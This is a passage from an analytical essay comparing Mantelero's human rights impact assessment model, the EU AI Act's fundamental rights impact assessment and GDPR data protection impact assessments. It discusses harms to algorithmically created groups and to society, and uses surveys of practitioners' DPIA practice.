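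Mantelero rejects purely internal assessment for large projects. His example is the plan by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, for a data-driven district on Toronto's waterfront. The plan covered transport, buildings, energy and social services, and a new body called the Urban Data Trust would have approved the collection and use of data there. Separate assessments of each sensor and service would have missed their combined effect, including the shift of public decisions to private actors. Mantelero wants independent assessors for such projects, with no legal or material ties to the parties. This is sensible, but it leaves the assessment of most ordinary AI products, such as recruitment software, to the companies that make or use them.

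### How much depends on expert judgement?

The scores look more exact than they are. Mantelero says that most of the ratings come from expert opinion rather than measurement, which is why they give only a range of risk. For the doll, he rates gravity and effort as low because the value-laden lines were not particularly controversial and parents could talk to their children about them. Someone more worried about gender stereotypes might rate both as medium. Severity would then be medium, and on his own tables the overall impact would be medium both before and after the changes, so the measures that seemed to solve the problem would appear to have had no effect.

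The scale can also hide disagreement between ratings. After the changes to the doll's data protection, Mantelero rates the likelihood as low in his text but medium in his summary table, and the overall result is medium either way. An organisation using the method would do well to publish its reasons for each rating, because readers can infer little about them from the final band.

The ethical and social layer relies even more on judgement, as it has no scores or case law. Mantelero criticises ethical guidelines for AI as vague, inconsistent and dependent on local context, but the committees he proposes would have to work with the same kind of values. To address this, he wants the committees to be independent and multidisciplinary, to document their work and to involve the people affected. He also warns against "participation washing", in which an organisation steers the public towards the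 answer it wants.

How well expert committees work would depend largely on who appoints their members and whether anyone has to follow their advice. Mantelero suggests that the committees could be mandatory when public bodies use AI in exercising their powers, but voluntary for private companies. He describes the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. The board reviewed products during development and persuaded the company to make some changes. But it could only make recommendations, which he notes business interests could easily override, and a voluntary HRESIA committee would have the same problem.

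### From HRESIA to the AI Act

The AI Act turned part of this programme into law through the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the FRIA to both the HRIA and the DPIA. He credits the European Parliament with getting it into the Act. The Commission's proposal had emphasised fundamental rights but, in his view, failed to build them properly into its risk model.

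Mantelero is not entirely satisfied with the AI Act, which is mainly a product safety law and tolerates some risk to people for the sake of innovation. He calls the design of models for identifying and assessing risks to fundamental rights the "elephant in the room" of the Act. His article therefore sets out the building blocks of a template for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs), which he also intends for use beyond the cases listed in Article 27.

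The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in the EU AI Act corresponds to the human rights layer of Mantelero's Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA). Article 27 of the Act does not require a deployer to ask whether a community wants the system or whether a solution without AI would work better.

One objection to the FRIA is that the DPIA had already made it superfluous, since a DPIA must assess risks to people's rights and freedoms in general. Mantelero refers readers to his earlier work on the limits of the DPIA. *Beyond Data* makes two relevant points, that DPIA models have in practice neglected most rights other than data protection, and that some AI systems use no personal data, so there is no DPIA to rely on.

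Neither point fully defeats the objection. Poor practice could be a reason to improve the DPIA instead of adding a second assessment. Mantelero also acknowledges that the AI applications that cause most concern, such as those that control access to welfare, largely use personal data. In those cases, the FRIA's advantage is that it more clearly covers people whose data the system does not use.

Mantelero writes that the FRIA should draw on experience with the DPIA and that organisations must integrate the FRIA with the other risk assessments they are required to carry out. A bank could therefore examine its credit-scoring system once and use the findings for both assessments, as long as it assessed each affected right on its own terms.

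## Whether DPIAs miss harms to groups and to society

An assessment that rates every right separately, as Mantelero proposes, can still miss a harm because it considers people one at a time. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the Individual*, distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm from AI. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) gives examples of each. An individual harm affects an identifiable person, such as someone wrongfully prosecuted because of a biased facial recognition system. A collective harm affects people who share a characteristic, such as skin colour or similar browsing habits. A societal harm damages something everyone shares, such as the democratic process or the rule of law.

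According to Smuha, a collective harm can be seen as the sum of harms to individuals, but a societal harm is more than that. She argues that societal harm often goes unnoticed and that remedies for individual and collective harm do not always work against it.

### Groups that an algorithm creates

Discrimination law developed around traits such as sex and religion, and people usually know whether they belong to such a group. Mantelero points out that algorithms also sort people by shopping habits, lifestyle or the people they know. These groups keep changing, and a person can move from one to another. The members don't know each other and often don't know how belonging to the group affects them, so they can hardly organise or choose someone to speak for them.

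One of his examples is the US insurer Progressive, which offered its best rates only to drivers who installed a monitoring device. The system counted late-night driving against them. People on low incomes are more likely to work night shifts, so they would pay more because of the risks drunk drivers create at those hours.

In a chapter of *Group Privacy*, edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), Kammourieh, Baar and colleagues warn that an organisation can target a group without the group, or even the organisation's own data analysts, knowing it. This makes the criticism of DPIAs more serious, because a controller cannot assess the risk to a group it hasn't noticed. Helm (2016), in *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*, also treats people's ignorance of the groups they are in as a main challenge.

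The best reply is that nothing in the GDPR stops a controller from comparing groups. Janssen, Seng Ah Lee and Singh (2022), in *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments*, read the DPIA as already covering the risks that an AI system poses to fundamental rights. Like Mantelero, they blame the guidance for concentrating on data protection. Under their own method, an organisation would:

1. define the system's purposes and tasks, and who is responsible for what;
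2. assess the risks in the system's development;
3. justify why the risks of infringing people's rights are proportionate;
4. adopt organisational or technical measures to reduce those risks.

At the third step, an insurer would have to defend charging night-shift workers more, but only if it had found that its system did so. The method therefore still depends on someone looking for the group.

A human rights assessment would not automatically be better than a DPIA at identifying harms to groups. Mantelero concedes that legal scholarship on human rights, like data protection law, focuses mainly on the individual. He adds that several rights and principles in human rights charters do address group issues. To cover more of these issues, he relies on participation and the ethical and social part of HRESIA.

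So when a group's members are in the data, the problem is mainly how controllers use the DPIA. The law contributes by not saying which groups to compare. Recital 71 of the GDPR, which warns against discrimination in automated decisions, lists familiar grounds such as ethnic origin, religion and health. A controller that checked only those would miss the night-shift workers.

### Three quarters of the errors in one district

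Suppose, with new numbers, that the invented benefits office uses its fraud software in two districts of equal size:

| | District A | District B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate of wrong flags | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Claimants wrongly flagged | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Share of all errors | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The risk to any one claimant looks low, since even in District B 97 out of 100 claimants are never wrongly flagged. The overall error rate of 2% does not show the difference between the districts, but three quarters of the errors occur in District B. If the software worked as well there as in District A, it would wrongly flag 1,000 fewer people.

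A competent DPIA would catch this disparity. The office knows where its claimants live, so it only has to calculate the error rate for each district. It could then look for the cause and have investigators check flags from District B before payments stop. It should also find out whether the district is a proxy for something like ethnic origin, because the software may then be discriminating indirectly.

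An assessor using Mantelero's risk scores could reasonably give a 3% error rate the lowest score for both probability and exposure, so the scores alone would not reveal the disparity. Under either method, the assessor has to compare the districts to find it.

A DPIA might not catch the harm if people who are wrongly flagged stop claiming. Suppose the software would wrongly flag the same 1,500 people in District B the following year, but 1,000 of them have given up claiming. District B would then have 49,000 claimants and 500 errors, a rate of about 1%. The office would see that the gap had closed, but only because most of the people it had harmed had left.

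Other residents who are entitled to benefits might hear about the suspensions and never apply. The office would have no claims from them to analyse, and no error rate would show how many people in District B had stopped trusting it. To find out, the office would have to estimate how many residents are eligible and compare that with the number who claim, or ask people why they stay away. Article 35 allows a controller to include this work in its DPIA but does not clearly require it.

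### People outside the data and effects that build up

Mantelero gives another example of people in a similar position to residents who never apply for benefits. Boston used a smartphone app, StreetBump, to detect potholes as people drove. Older and poorer residents were less likely to have smartphones, so the app would have under-reported the potholes in their streets. Boston noticed the bias and corrected for it, but a less careful city might have sent its repair crews to the wealthier areas, harming people who did not appear in the data at all.

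A narrow reading of Article 35 leaves these people out, so the law is part of the problem, as it is with the bus routes planned from phone data.

Effects that build up across many organisations are also hard for a DPIA to capture. Suppose ten employers in a town buy the same recruitment software and it wrongly rejects the same applicant every time. Each employer sees one rejected application, but the applicant can't find a job. Heidi Lund, an adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues in the board's *Collective Societal Risks* that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals, and overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

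The GDPR lets a single assessment cover a set of similar operations with similar high risks, and recital 92 suggests a broader assessment when several controllers plan to introduce a common application across an industry. The ten employers could therefore assess the software together, but they don't have to, and employers that buy the same product independently may not know about each other.

The other reply comes from the Article 29 Working Party, which said in a 2014 statement on the risk-based approach that risk includes general societal impact. On that view, the benefits office's DPIA should cover lost trust in the office. The statement is evidence of how the authorities understood risk, but it predates the GDPR and does not bind controllers. It also leaves controllers to work out how to measure societal impact.

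In *Normative Considerations on Impact Assessments in EU Digital Policy*, Chiara and Galli find six shortcomings in EU impact assessments: box-ticking, a lack of varied expertise, weak involvement of the people affected, weak independent checks, limited publication and difficulty with measurement. There is no common unit for weighing one right against another, and they expect effects on elections or public debate to be just as hard to quantify. They propose that assessors state their value judgements openly so that other people can contest them.

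Chiara and Galli see the same weaknesses in the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and, to varying degrees, in the risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act. These weaknesses are therefore a poor argument for replacing the DPIA with a FRIA. Chiara and Galli share Mantelero's view of common DPIA methods and think a DPIA should legally cover every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

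The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their effects on society, including on civic discourse, elections and public health. They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish a report on the results. Article 35 of the GDPR is less explicit on all of these points, so a controller that ignores societal harm can often say that it followed the text.

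### Do the people affected have a say?

Smuha proposes mandatory impact assessments that give society a chance to comment, and independent public monitoring of AI's effects. Smuha also wants people to have rights to information, to justice and to participation in public decisions on AI without having to show individual harm. With these rights, a resident of District B could ask for the error rates in both districts without first proving that the software had wrongly flagged her.

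Chiara and Galli warn that without wide participation, an assessment may underweight interests that conflict with the organisation's own. The FRIA does not solve this problem. The European Parliament wanted most deployers to involve representatives of the people affected and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond, but in the final AI Act only the non-binding recitals recommend involving such representatives. The GDPR's duty to seek people's views "where appropriate" is slightly stronger.

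A defender of the DPIA could add that a controller can consult a group created by an algorithm even though the members can't find each other, because the controller has their details and could write to a sample of them. It could not reach people outside its data this way, but it could ask a tenants' association or a welfare charity to speak for them.

Two recent studies suggest that controllers seldom try to involve data subjects. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 data protection officers, lawyers, consultants and other professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. Nineteen of them worked in Europe. Of the 21 who discussed involving data subjects, eleven said it happened rarely or never and five said they did it. Six treated an employee council as the data subjects, which makes sense for software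 that monitors staff but not for software that scores customers. Some gave cost or confidentiality as reasons for not involving data subjects, and one said that clients saw no reason to consult anyone.

For *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (2026), Hansen, Runge and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey in March 2025 and received 29 usable responses. Only five respondents (17%) said their DPIA team included a representative of the individuals affected. A team can consult affected people without making them members, so this figure may understate how often organisations ask for their views.

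The law requires controllers to consult people only "where appropriate", and many seem to use this wording to avoid consultation even when it would not be very difficult.

### What practitioners say about focus, publication and the FRIA

Many of the interviewees knew that a DPIA should address risks to data subjects, but they reported that organisations often focus on risks to themselves. Wairimu and colleagues put this first among the organisational and cultural problems that 23 of the 26 interviewees described, although they do not say how many mentioned it. Of the 22 who explained how they identify risks, seven started from the harm that data subjects might suffer. Eleven relied on brainstorming, discussion and professional experience, which may work well but makes it easy to overlook some of the people affected. The focus on organisational risk is a problem with how organisations use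 DPIAs, because Article 35 clearly concerns people's rights and not the controller's exposure to fines.

Few organisations publish their DPIAs. Ten of the 21 interviewees who discussed the matter said DPIAs were not published, and five said they did publish them. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 7% of respondents (two people) said their organisation made its DPIAs public, and 41% said it shared them with outside parties on request. The law is the main obstacle, because it allows controllers to keep DPIAs private. Outsiders who might notice that District B has most of the errors won't normally see the figures.

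About a third of the survey's respondents said they did not involve third parties at any stage of a DPIA, although most of these respondents still asked third parties for information. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such contact is enough to find the risks that arise when several organisations process data together. In the other study, a privacy adviser in the Netherlands described an "umbrella" DPIA that identified the common risks of a cloud service and helped in negotiations with the provider. The same approach could help the ten employers in the recruitment example.

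Both studies have clear limits:

- Wairimu and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional networks and asked them to recommend others. This "snowball" method tends to reach people who know each other and take an interest in the subject. They do not claim that their findings apply to privacy professionals in general.
- Hansen and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, as well as social media, and acknowledge that their respondents are probably more involved in data protection than the average member of an organisation. With 29 responses, a single person changes a result by more than three percentage points.
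- The studies are not fully independent. They recruited in the same spring from overlapping fields, and Meiko Jensen, who co-wrote the survey paper, commented on the interview guide. Some people may have taken part in both.

Practice elsewhere could well be worse, since both samples probably overrepresent people who take DPIAs seriously. But the studies relied on what professionals said about their work, and neither checked completed DPIAs for missing harms. They support the claim that the people affected rarely take part, but they can't show how often a DPIA overlooks harm to a group or whether consultation would have revealed it. In the survey, 58% of respondents rated their organisation's DPIAs as good or very good, and only one rated them as poor.

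There is even less evidence on the FRIA. Five of the 26 interviewees had carried one out, 16 had not or were unfamiliar with it, and the other five did not say. This is unsurprising, as the AI Act did not yet require one. Several interviewees complained that there was no accepted method. One pointed out that a deployer may have little power to fix a much larger provider's system, which would remain a problem even with a good template.

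Of the sixteen interviewees who gave opinions on the FRIA, eight discussed combining it with the DPIA. Some expected this to save time and money. One lawyer suggested widening the DPIA to cover the FRIA's requirements but warned against treating the two as identical. Worries about "assessment fatigue" also came up. An interviewee at a large organisation said that a privacy team that assessed fundamental rights might intrude on another team's work. In such an organisation, a combined form could still leave nobody responsible for noticing that people in District B had stopped claiming.
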